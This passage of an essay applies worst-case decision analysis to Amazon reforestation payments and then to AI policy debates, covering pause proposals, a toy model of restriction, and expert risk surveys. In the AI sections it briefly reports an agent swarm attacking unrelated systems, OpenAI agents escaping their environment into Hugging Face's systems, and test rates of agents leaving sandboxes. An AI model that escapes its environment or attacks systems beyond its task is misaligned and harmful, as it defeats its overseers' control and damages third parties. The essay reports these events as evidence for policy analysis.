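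The cancellation is not perfect in the full model, because the payment also shifts the planner's doubts from cattle to carbon. Cattle then look almost as valuable to her as in the baseline, but her own emission price is still $4.8, so she restores slightly less forest. The lower price also explains about three-quarters of the fall in her total value at $25, because the same forest is worth less to her.

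All this assumes that the planner of 1995–2008 had the same doubts as the planner of the future. When Assunção and colleagues offered no payment and used a price of $6.8 for planners with and without doubts, farmland grew substantially under the planner without doubts but not under the planner with them. When they used the price inferred for each planner, farmland grew under both, and slightly more under the planner with doubts. If Brazil's past governments were confident about cattle and a future government is not, the first comparison applies, and doubt matters much more than in the second.

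### Checking the shifts against measurement error

The baseline comes from a regression on measured data, so a reader can compare a site's shifted distribution with the regression's errors. Assunção and colleagues have put the calibrated data online, so someone who knows a particular basin can check its figures.

With ξ at 1 and no payment, the value of cattle output falls by 24% although the planner farms slightly more land. The worst case must therefore lower productivity on the farmed land by roughly a quarter. A drop of that size would be unremarkable in a single municipality, where actual revenue often differs from the prediction by more. It is a much stronger claim about the whole region, because independent local errors should mostly average out.

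Looking at one site at a time can hide this problem. Suppose the adversary lowers productivity by half a standard deviation in each of 70 basins with independent errors. If surveyors later measured the true productivity of one basin, a likelihood test between the baseline and the worst case would pick the wrong one 40% of the time. With measurements from all 70, it would be wrong 2% of the time. An inspector therefore needs the relative entropy of the whole distribution, which the paper does not report, as well as the site charts.

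There are nevertheless good reasons to think the baseline is too optimistic about cattle. Revenue per hectare in the Amazon fell between 2006 and 2017, unlike in the rest of Brazil. Assunção and colleagues also lacked data on the cost of labour and other inputs, so the model counts all revenue as a gain, as if those inputs had no alternative use. If they could earn a quarter of the revenue elsewhere, the worst case at ξ = 1 would be closer to the truth than the baseline. At ξ = 0.5 the value of cattle output falls by half, which is harder to defend without cost data.

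The posterior also leaves out some measurement error. It covers uncertainty about each site's predicted productivity, but not the gap between actual and predicted productivity (the 13% for carbon mentioned earlier). A systematic error in the satellite estimates would pass into the baseline. A reader who compares the shifts only with the published posterior may therefore overestimate how extreme some of them are.

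The adversary cannot change the speed of regrowth, but Assunção and colleagues separately checked their assumed regrowth curve against satellite data on 21.3 million hectares of recovering forest. They found that young forests store carbon faster than the model assumes.

In a coarser, 78-site version of the model, they also let a second adversary distort how cattle prices move. Prices switch between a low and a high level, and in the baseline a low price has a 71% chance of still being low a year later. With no payment and a penalty of 0.5, the worst case raises this to 98% in the first year and cuts the chance that a high price stays high from 83% to 16%. If those probabilities persisted, low prices would last about 50 years on average instead of three or four. The price record covers only 1995 to 2017, but that is long enough to make such a pattern look very unlikely. At a payment of $15,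 the same penalty barely changes the probabilities because the planner keeps so few cattle.

### Land claims, enforcement and a drying forest

The inferred emission price rests on the assumption that a single planner chose past deforestation in order to raise cattle. *Carbon prices and reforestation in tropical forests* (Scheinkman, 2024) gives a different account of the ranchers' motives. Most clearing since 1988 has been illegal, and many ranchers keep cattle mainly to establish a claim to public land, hoping the next amnesty will make it theirs. Poor cattle productivity would not deter these ranchers, so if claiming land was the main motive for clearing, it is unclear what the fall from $6.8 to $4.8 would mean.

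Assunção and colleagues reply that governments can stop illegal clearing when they choose to, so the state of the forest reflects official priorities. Brazil did cut deforestation by more than 80% between 2004 and 2012, but this means that enforcement changed during the period they used to infer the price. *Deforestation Slowdown in the Brazilian Amazon* (2012) estimated that policies introduced from 2004 and 2008 prevented 56% of the clearing that would otherwise have occurred in 2005–2009. A single price for 1995–2008 therefore averages over lax and strict governments. According to Scheinkman, Brazil later abandoned its successful satellite-based enforcement programme, and no worst case for soil or trees includes the chance of this happening again.

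Politics also affects whether a deal would last. As the forest matures it captures less carbon, the payments shrink, and Brazil may prefer to start clearing again. Assunção and colleagues suggest putting 15% of each payment into a fund that Brazil would lose if it broke the agreement. If the fund starts paying out interest after 21 years, Brazil never gains by leaving. Their calculation assumes constant cattle prices and no doubts about productivity, so it doesn't include the planner's worst case.

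The model's most serious omission is probably the forest's dependence on its own rainfall. Thomas Lovejoy and Carlos Nobre warned in 2018 that clearing about 20% of the Amazon might push it past a tipping point, after which large areas would be too dry for rainforest. Without payments, clearing in the model reaches that level, but the model has no tipping point, so the adversary cannot make one more likely. The model also leaves out the way clearing one site can dry out another. Scheinkman reports research in which this effect doubles the original damage on average.

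Scheinkman argues that including these effects would increase the gains from restoring the forest. The same effects could also reduce how much carbon the payments buy. In a discussion published with Scheinkman's paper, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund pointed to evidence that the south-eastern Amazon already emits more carbon than it absorbs. Yet the worst case at $25 lowers 30-year capture by only about 2%, from 17.8 to 17.4 billion tonnes. The worst case can differ only slightly from the baseline because the regression fits the forest of 2017 closely, but that fit is not evidence about how the trees would survive decades of hotter, drier weather. Assunção and colleagues recommend paying Brazil according to the area it restores. This would shift the risk from Brazil to the buyers, who could end up paying for carbon that the trees never store.

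## AI policy: what a worst-case argument would have to publish

Assunção and colleagues could compare their worst case with a cattle census and satellite images. People who disagree about how fast companies should develop artificial intelligence have much less evidence to check theirs against, because the outcomes they fear most have never happened. Some fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Others fear that careless developers will overtake careful ones who slow down, or that delay will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Although none of these arguments is a robust-control calculation, each recommends a policy because of something that might go wrong, so readers can fairly ask how likely that would have to be for the policy to make sense.

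### Arguments for slowing down or stopping

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress at the *frontier*, meaning the most capable models. One of his reasons was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He thinks this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

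His other reason was an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

This is unusually specific, because it includes a mechanism, a date and a loss. It does not include a probability, and the loss is only a starting point, since Amodei expects the potential damage to keep growing. He also thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk, but he does not estimate the risk with or without that research.

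Amodei turned these concerns into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). One proposal would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

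He is right that publishing a single probability of disaster would be a mistake. An analyst needs one for each policy, just as Barnett and colleagues' planner needs a chance of success for each research budget. But "very small" could mean one in a hundred or one in a million, and those call for very different policies if the loss is human extinction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts that careful work will make AI turn out well. That assertion is effectively part of Amodei's baseline, and a critic would want to examine it as closely as his fears.

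In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends a general pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it can without losing. He recommends this because making very capable AI safe could take many years, much longer than the American lead over China.

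According to Lifland, his group's model implies that a 60–90 day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, adopted as an experiment, would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. These figures are useful for comparing restrictions, but months of delay are valuable only if they raise the chance of solving the safety problem in time. Amodei thinks a year or two could help greatly, while Lifland thinks solving it will take many years. If each published a probability distribution for the time required, readers could see how much of their disagreement about policy came from their different estimates of that time.

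The mathematician Olle Häggström argues for stopping, without quantifying the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with no idea where the edge is. He says the driver should stop the car. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 km/h after reading about the 14-day wait.

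The image of a car approaching an edge is persuasive because a driver usually loses almost nothing by stopping. But a driver taking a badly injured passenger to hospital would want some idea of how far away the edge was before deciding to stop. Opponents of a pause believe that AI developers are in a similar position because a delay would hold back urgently needed benefits, or that a rival would develop the technology first and decide who benefits from it.

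### The China argument and the cost of delay

Amodei gives both main arguments against a pause. He calls it infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and partly because AI has great benefits.

The first argument depends on how likely it is that restriction would make the United States lose a lead it would otherwise have kept, and how likely it is that the country overtaking it would build AI less safely or use it to dominate others. A person could be confident that Chinese leadership in AI would be dangerous and still doubt that a particular restriction would bring it about. The length of the lead matters a great deal. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei believes that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Someone who fears Chinese leadership could therefore support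 a 90-day wait but oppose a pause of several years.

Another version concerns feasibility. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would require agreement between well-resourced laboratories in several countries. This is a good reason to expect less from a pause by one country. Using it to argue against negotiations would also require an estimate of how likely they are to fail and what would be lost by trying.

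The case from lost benefits differs because its bad outcome is not a rare event. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, some delays will certainly cause deaths. Suppose AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year and a restriction postpones this by one year. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, the restriction saves lives on average if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than about an eighth of a percentage point. Anyone who thinks no restriction could achieve even this should say so, because the case from lost benefits depends on it.

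The size of the benefit also depends on what the government restricts. A rule against using new models for AI research would still let hospitals and drug companies use them. It would delay some cures by slowing the arrival of better models, but it would not delay all the benefits of AI by the full waiting period.

### Existing robust analyses

No published study of AI policy appears to use the entropy penalty or the smooth ambiguity model to display a worst-case distribution over AI outcomes. The closest work is by the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, who study a different kind of doubt.

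*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models a regulator and a firm that start with the same estimate of the probability that a technology is safe. The firm is more willing to take risks, and it learns privately about the dangers as it develops the technology. The regulator does not know how the firm will learn, so the adversary chooses the learning process that is worst for the regulator.

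If the regulator sets no hard limit, the worst-case process keeps the firm just confident enough to continue. Suppose the technology has an 80% chance of being safe, and the firm will continue only if it is 90% sure. The adversary lets the firm discover the danger in 11% of all cases. In the other 89%, the firm finds nothing wrong, so its confidence rises to 0.80/0.89, or about 90%, and it continues. A dangerous technology then goes ahead 44% of the time. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence would have stopped it, but she cannot see what the firm knows.

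Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". Their robust rule leaves additional research untaxed up to a hard limit and forbids anything beyond it. In their 2025 version, the limit moves as the regulator learns.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also inspect the worst case in something like Good's spirit. They write that robustness is not often a good guide to policy, but defend it here because this worst case is natural. When the possible harms are rare and extreme, a long period without a disaster makes developers more confident whether or not the technology is safe. This is a good reason to distrust a company's growing confidence. But the adversary cannot change the initial 80%, so the model does not help people who disagree about how dangerous AI is in the first place.

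The worst-case loss can also be unbounded. In one of their examples, the chance that a dangerous technology survives to level l falls in proportion to exp(−2 × firm's risk aversion × l), while the regulator's loss grows as exp(regulator's risk aversion × l). If the regulator's risk aversion is more than twice the firm's, the expected loss grows without limit as the maximum possible level rises. As with climate sensitivity, the result then depends on where the analyst sets that maximum.

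*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who maximises ordinary expected utility and faces no adversary. With a realistic aversion to risk, the planner would avoid developing transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. This caution comes from the utility function, as it did in Weitzman's dismal theorem. There is no separate worst case to inspect, so a critic should question the baseline probability and the value placed on extinction.

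### Five things to publish

Someone who wanted to defend an AI policy in the way that robust Bayesians recommend would have to publish the following.

1. A baseline probability for each outcome under each policy, with its source.
2. The alternatives that the adversary may choose, and the penalty parameter ξ.
3. The cost of each outcome on a common scale, and the largest possible loss.
4. The worst-case probabilities of concrete events, for the recommended policy.
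5. The results of letting the adversary distort one channel at a time, as Barnett and colleagues did for climate policy.

The baseline will be the hardest part to agree on. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey in which roughly half of top AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. They also cite a forecasting study in which the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates differed by a factor of about 100. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes that scenarios in which people lose control of AI are only weakly plausible, but recommends more research on them. An author could start from any of these, but should explain the choice and state what period and policy the baseline assumes. An estimate that is low because forecasters expected governments to restrict AI can't serve as the baseline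 for a policy of leaving AI unrestricted.

The list of events may be as disputed as the probabilities. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that analysts cannot yet name many of the catastrophes that AI might cause. A penalised adversary cannot add these missing events to the list.

Their remedy is to have one team write detailed scenarios and have insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. They take the idea from terrorism insurance, where a US programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta. A similar exercise for Amodei's hijacked internet could describe which services fail, for how long, and what the attackers do next.

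Underwriters would probably estimate the damage better than the probability, since they have seen long network failures but none from this cause. The detail is also a risk, because each addition makes the story less likely to happen exactly as told but often makes it feel more believable. Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the underwriters independent of the storytellers, which should help.

The analyst needs to separate the channels because pessimism about different things can push policy in opposite directions. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025) reports this for climate damages and the cost of cutting emissions. For AI, fear of losing control is a reason for restriction, whereas fear of losing the lead is a reason to move faster. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* also recommends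 separating loss of control from deliberate misuse. A restriction might work much better against one than the other.

### A government with two fears

An invented example shows what such a publication might contain. A government chooses a level of restriction on AI development, a, from 0 (no restriction) to 1 (a complete halt). Restriction itself causes a loss of a². A catastrophe has a baseline probability of 5% and causes a loss of 10(1 − a), so a complete halt would prevent all the harm from it. There is also an independent 20% chance that restriction lets a less careful developer take the lead, which causes a loss of 2a.

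If the government trusts these figures, its expected cost is a² + 0.5(1 − a) + 0.4a, which is lowest at a = 0.05. More generally, if the probability of catastrophe is p and the probability of losing the lead is q, its best choice is

a = 5p − q,

as long as this is between 0 and 1.

If the adversary can change both probabilities and ξ = 5, the exponential formula multiplies the odds of catastrophe by exp(10(1 − a)/5) and the odds of losing the lead by exp(2a/5). The government's robust choice is the value of a that equals 5p − q, where p and q are the resulting worst-case probabilities. The table also shows the results when the adversary can change only one probability.

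| Doubts about | Restriction chosen | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of losing the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 5% | 20% |
| Catastrophe | 0.47 | 13.3% | 20% |
| Losing the lead | 0.05 | 5% | 20.3% |
| Both | 0.45 | 13.6% | 23.0% |

At a = 0.45, the adversary roughly triples the odds of catastrophe and raises the odds of losing the lead by a fifth. Nearly all the extra restriction comes from doubts about catastrophe, but a minister who saw only the 0.45 might think that the government had balanced two fears. The minister should therefore ask about the 13.6% probability of catastrophe before the 23.0% probability of losing the lead.

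The second fear looks unimportant partly because of how the test works. A government that doubts only the chance of losing the lead hardly restricts AI (a = 0.05), so it would lose only 0.1 if another developer overtook it, and the adversary gains almost nothing by making that more likely. Once doubts about catastrophe raise the restriction to 0.45, the loss from being overtaken rises to 0.9, and the adversary gains more by making it likelier.

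### How the assumed losses change the display

The 10 and the 2 are assumptions about values as well as facts. People who disagree about AI policy would choose very different numbers. The next table keeps the baseline probabilities and ξ the same but changes the losses.

| Cost of catastrophe with no restriction | Cost of losing the lead under a complete halt | Ordinary best restriction | Robust restriction | Worst-case chance of catastrophe | Worst-case chance of losing the lead |
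|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 11.6% | 20.5% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 13.6% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 10.5% | 25.6% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 6.2% | 26.9% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.28 | 18.1% | 24.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 24.6% | 22.9% |

Making the catastrophe four times as damaging cuts its displayed probability from 13.6% to 6.2%, for the same reason that heavier flood damage lowered the town's worst-case flood probability. An official who judged policies by that probability alone would find the more drastic one easier to accept.

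The last row may be even more misleading. When losing the lead is as bad as a catastrophe, the government hardly restricts AI, yet the displayed chance of catastrophe rises to 24.6%. This figure is high because fear of a rival keeps the government from restricting AI, which leaves it exposed to the catastrophe, but a critic might take it as a sign of exaggerated fears about AI. Readers therefore need to see the losses and the policy beside the probabilities.

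The display also depends on how well restriction works, which Amodei and Lifland disagree about. Suppose the losses are 10 and 2, but even a complete halt prevents only half of the harm. A government without doubts would then not restrict AI at all. The robust government chooses a restriction level of 0.33, and its worst-case chance of catastrophe rises from 13.6% to 21.9%.

The upper limit on losses strongly affects the worst-case probability of a catastrophe if the government cannot restrict AI very far. Suppose a cannot exceed 0.3 for political reasons. If a catastrophe causes a loss of 10, its worst-case probability is 17.6%. If the loss is 100, which someone thinking of extinction might consider far too low, the probability is above 99.99%. The government chooses a restriction of 0.3 in both cases, despite the difference in the displayed probabilities.

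As in Barnett and colleagues' papers, a value of ξ means little unless the reader also knows the scale of the losses. If the analyst doubled every loss here, a ξ of 10 would have the same effect as a ξ of 5 does now.

The choice of baseline matters at least as much. With the original losses and ξ still at 5, raising the baseline probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% raises the restriction from zero to 0.66 and the worst-case probability from 0.7% to 18.1%. The two quartiles in the forecasting study also differ by a factor of 100.

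Finally, the example treats the two dangers as separate, but many people who worry about China fear that a less careful developer would take the lead and then cause the catastrophe that the restriction was supposed to prevent. Suppose that restriction gives no protection against catastrophe once the lead is lost, so that a catastrophe then causes the full loss of 10. A government with no doubts would choose a = 0, and the robust government would choose 0.35 instead of 0.45.

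The worst-case chance of catastrophe is now 19.1%, and the chance of losing the lead is 25.1%. The two events are also positively correlated in the worst case, although they are independent in the baseline. The chance that both happen rises from 1% to 7.0%, but it would be only 4.8% if they were still independent. Readers can't infer this correlation from the two separate probabilities, so the analyst should also publish the probability that both events happen.

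## AI policy: testing the displayed worst case

Suppose an advocate of AI restrictions publishes a baseline in which AI has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a worst case in which the chance is 5%. Critics could apply the tests that economists have used on consumption growth, interest rates and cattle, but they would have much less data, and some people would object to the testing itself.

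### A short record with no catastrophe

In the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, AI has not caused a catastrophe of the kind the advocate fears. The probability of four years without one is 0.99⁴, or 96%, if the yearly risk is 1%, and 0.95⁴, or 81%, if it is 5%. A test that picks the lower risk when nothing happens will therefore be wrong 81% of the time if the true risk is 5%. It will be wrong 4% of the time if the true risk is 1%, because a catastrophe might come early by chance. The average of the two, the detection error probability, is about 43%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

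So the worst case passes easily, but much more extreme ones pass too. The detection error is still 22% for a yearly risk of 20%, and 14% for 30%. Someone who at first thought yearly risks of 1% and 5% were equally likely should, after four quiet years, lower the probability of the 5% risk only from 50% to 46%.

Waiting longer cannot reduce the detection error below about 23% if a catastrophe can happen only once, even with a test that uses the date of the event. Over 40 years, a yearly risk of 1% has a 33% chance of producing a catastrophe, and a yearly risk of 5% has a 13% chance of not producing one. If the catastrophe is human extinction, no one can run the test afterwards.

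The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant from year to year, although companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that an analysis of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction. But that analysis would describe current AI, and people are worried about future systems.

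### Quantities that do produce data

Some of the steps that might lead to a catastrophe are much easier to observe, because developers can run the same safety test thousands of times. Suppose an AI agent leaves its assigned computer environment in 1 of every 1,000 runs under the baseline model and in 5 of every 1,000 under the worst case. The detection error is about 10% after 1,000 runs and below 1% after 4,000. A developer could distinguish the two rates in days, provided that the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

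Incidents outside the laboratory are rarer but show what can happen in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models. One incident is enough to reject a baseline in which such escapes never happen, but not enough to estimate their frequency.

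Forecasters have also made predictions about events that should produce data fairly soon. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who have unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round held in May and June 2026. The median probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

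The same experts forecast the cybercrime losses reported to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. Their median forecast for 2028 is $35 billion if AI progresses slowly and $50 billion if it progresses rapidly. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes another round, which covered the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The research organisation METR measures this length regularly.

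To estimate the probability of a catastrophe from any of these quantities, an analyst also needs the probabilities of the steps in between. An agent that escapes in a test may not escape in real use, its operators may stop it, and the damage may be repairable. *The Economics of p(doom)* multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. If safety tests determine the first probability and the adversary doubles each of the next three, the probability of catastrophe rises eightfold, although each doubling may not look extreme by itself.

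An analyst could follow Giacomini and colleagues and let the adversary change only the links that tests cannot measure. Critics would then have to examine those links by argument.

### What experts and forecasters expect

Without a record to test against, people often turn to expert opinion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and that some people who estimate the probability of "doom" mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

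In the 2026 LEAP round, "catastrophe" meant AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI remains only a capable assistant. If AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates for the same years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts answered several rounds of questions and saw one another's reasons. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. The study defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

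The largest survey of extinction risk is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey framed its questions. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it tried three wordings and that all gave a median of 5% or 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard University event.

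The oldest forecasts in the table come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants tried for months to change one another's minds. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes the tournament's results.

| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3%, middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
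| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Same | Median 0.38%, upper quartile 1% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, LEAP 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, slow progress | Median 2% |
| AI experts, LEAP 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, rapid progress | Median 10% |
| MIT's experts, late 2025 | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, no new precautions | Mean 21.5% |
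| Harvard audience, 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median between 40% and 60% |

The differences depend as much on who answered and what they were asked as on AI. The Harvard audience chose to attend a talk on the subject. The MIT figure is high partly because it is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise well above the median, as in the 2023 survey. The surveys also asked about different events. LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths, while MIT's requires a million deaths or some comparable harm. The LEAP experts gave a one-in-four chance that their event would happen by 2031 if it happened at all, which implies roughly a 16% chance by then. Yet MIT's experts gave a higher probability than that to a catastrophe from just one of their 24 types of risk.

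Surveys that do not ask for a probability are even harder to use. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2024 survey of more than 4,000 researchers. In that survey, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the reverse (Tech Brew, 2025). In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These results are compatible, because a technology can be good on balance and still arrive too fast. We cannot judge from either result whether 5% a year is a reasonable worst case.

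The LEAP forecasts help locate the disagreement. If rapid and slow progress are the only possibilities and equally likely, the forecasts imply about a 3% chance of catastrophe by 2050. An adversary who makes rapid progress certain can raise that only to 5%. A worst case above 5% must therefore include pessimism about what happens once AI is very capable, which data on the speed of progress cannot confirm or refute.

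### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not rely on any of these probabilities. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count how often similar events have happened, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. She can derive the probability from a trusted theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for AI. Or she can offer her own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

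A good track record would not solve the problem, because ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another. People who believe AI is dangerous may also be more likely to study it or take up forecasting, so averaging their answers could preserve a shared bias.

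Narayanan and Kapoor object on political as well as statistical grounds. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a guess does little to provide it. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagrees. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), she argues that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy, partly for accountability, since anyone can later check who predicted AI progress correctly. But accuracy about progress seems to be little help in judging who is right about existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 questions from the 2022 tournament and found no correlation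 between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

The same results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who uses these numbers should prefer those from superforecasters to those from AI experts. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more.

Another reply, from a reader named Aryeh Englander, is that uncertainty also applies to the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI is likely to increase existential risk, which is also a judgement about unprecedented events. If a policy should help even when the risk is negligible, Englander asks, shouldn't it also help when the risk is high? Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible principle about who should have to give reasons, but it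 has no bearing on how large the risk is.

A second reader doubted that anyone could define a baseline without precautions. Climate economists can describe a world without climate policy, but AI companies work on controlling their systems anyway because customers want products that do what they are told. That makes it hard to say what "no precautions" would mean. MIT's study shows the difficulty. The experts' average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% with "pragmatic mitigations", but each expert may have imagined very different measures.

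A robust planner can accept most of this criticism, since she wants a robust rule because she doubts the probabilities. The criticism still damages her argument, because the entropy penalty measures distance from a baseline, and if that baseline is a guess, the worst case is the same guess made more pessimistic by a formula.

### What a spread of opinion can support

Requiring a worst case to fall within the range of expert opinion would exclude almost no estimate of AI risk, alarming or reassuring. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. As with a high detection error, a wide spread of opinion makes a figure hard to reject without making it any more likely.

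The spread in expert estimates can also come from ignorance. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Some of them might change their estimates after reading the arguments, so a critic should give more weight to disagreement that remains after discussion.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 people who already disagreed about that risk. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose a government gives each group half the weight, for a baseline of about 10%, and lets the adversary change only these weights. With the losses and the penalty from the earlier example of a government with two fears, the adversary raises the concerned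 group's weight to 56%, which raises the worst-case probability to about 11%.

The adversary has barely moved the baseline, so this worst case is not extreme. But the 10% baseline depends on how the government averages the two estimates, a choice that looks purely technical. If it averages them on a logarithmic scale, which gives more influence to very low estimates, the baseline is about 1.5%. How to combine the estimates therefore matters much more here than how much to doubt the result.

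### Whether restriction works and what rivals do

Sims complained that economists let the adversary vary convenient details and left out the larger uncertainties. A display of AI risk could easily have the same flaw. Most of the surveys above collect estimates of how likely a catastrophe is, but a policymaker also needs to know how much a restriction would reduce that probability and whether other countries would adopt it too.

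Even supporters of a slowdown doubt that the means to carry one out exist. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, because the world lacks them today. One signatory warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse."

For example, suppose that for the same invented government, restriction either works as before or does nothing, each with a baseline probability of 50%. If the adversary can also change these probabilities, the robust level of restriction falls from 0.45 to 0.24, and the worst-case chance of catastrophe rises from 13.6% to about 24%. The worst-case chance that restriction does nothing is 53% overall, only slightly above the baseline, but 62% in the cases where a catastrophe happens. The analyst should publish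 both figures, because those are the cases the policy is meant to prevent.

People also disagree about how much of an obstacle rivals are to a pause. Axios quotes the US Treasury's objection that "the Chinese won't pause". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", and an expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, however, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, accuses the companies of exaggerating the extent to which this is purely a coordination problem.

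If the adversary can change only the danger of AI, the worst case will leave out this dispute. Forecasters could help examine it by estimating how fast Chinese developers will advance with and without US restrictions on American developers. The difference between the two estimates is what matters for policy. A single forecast of China's progress would combine both cases, since the median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system by 2030.

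### Objections to vetting

People often argue from a worst case because they believe nobody knows the probabilities. In Häggström's example, a driver in the fog has no idea where the cliff is. A critic who asks him whether a 13.6% chance of going over is plausible seems to be demanding the probability he declined to give.

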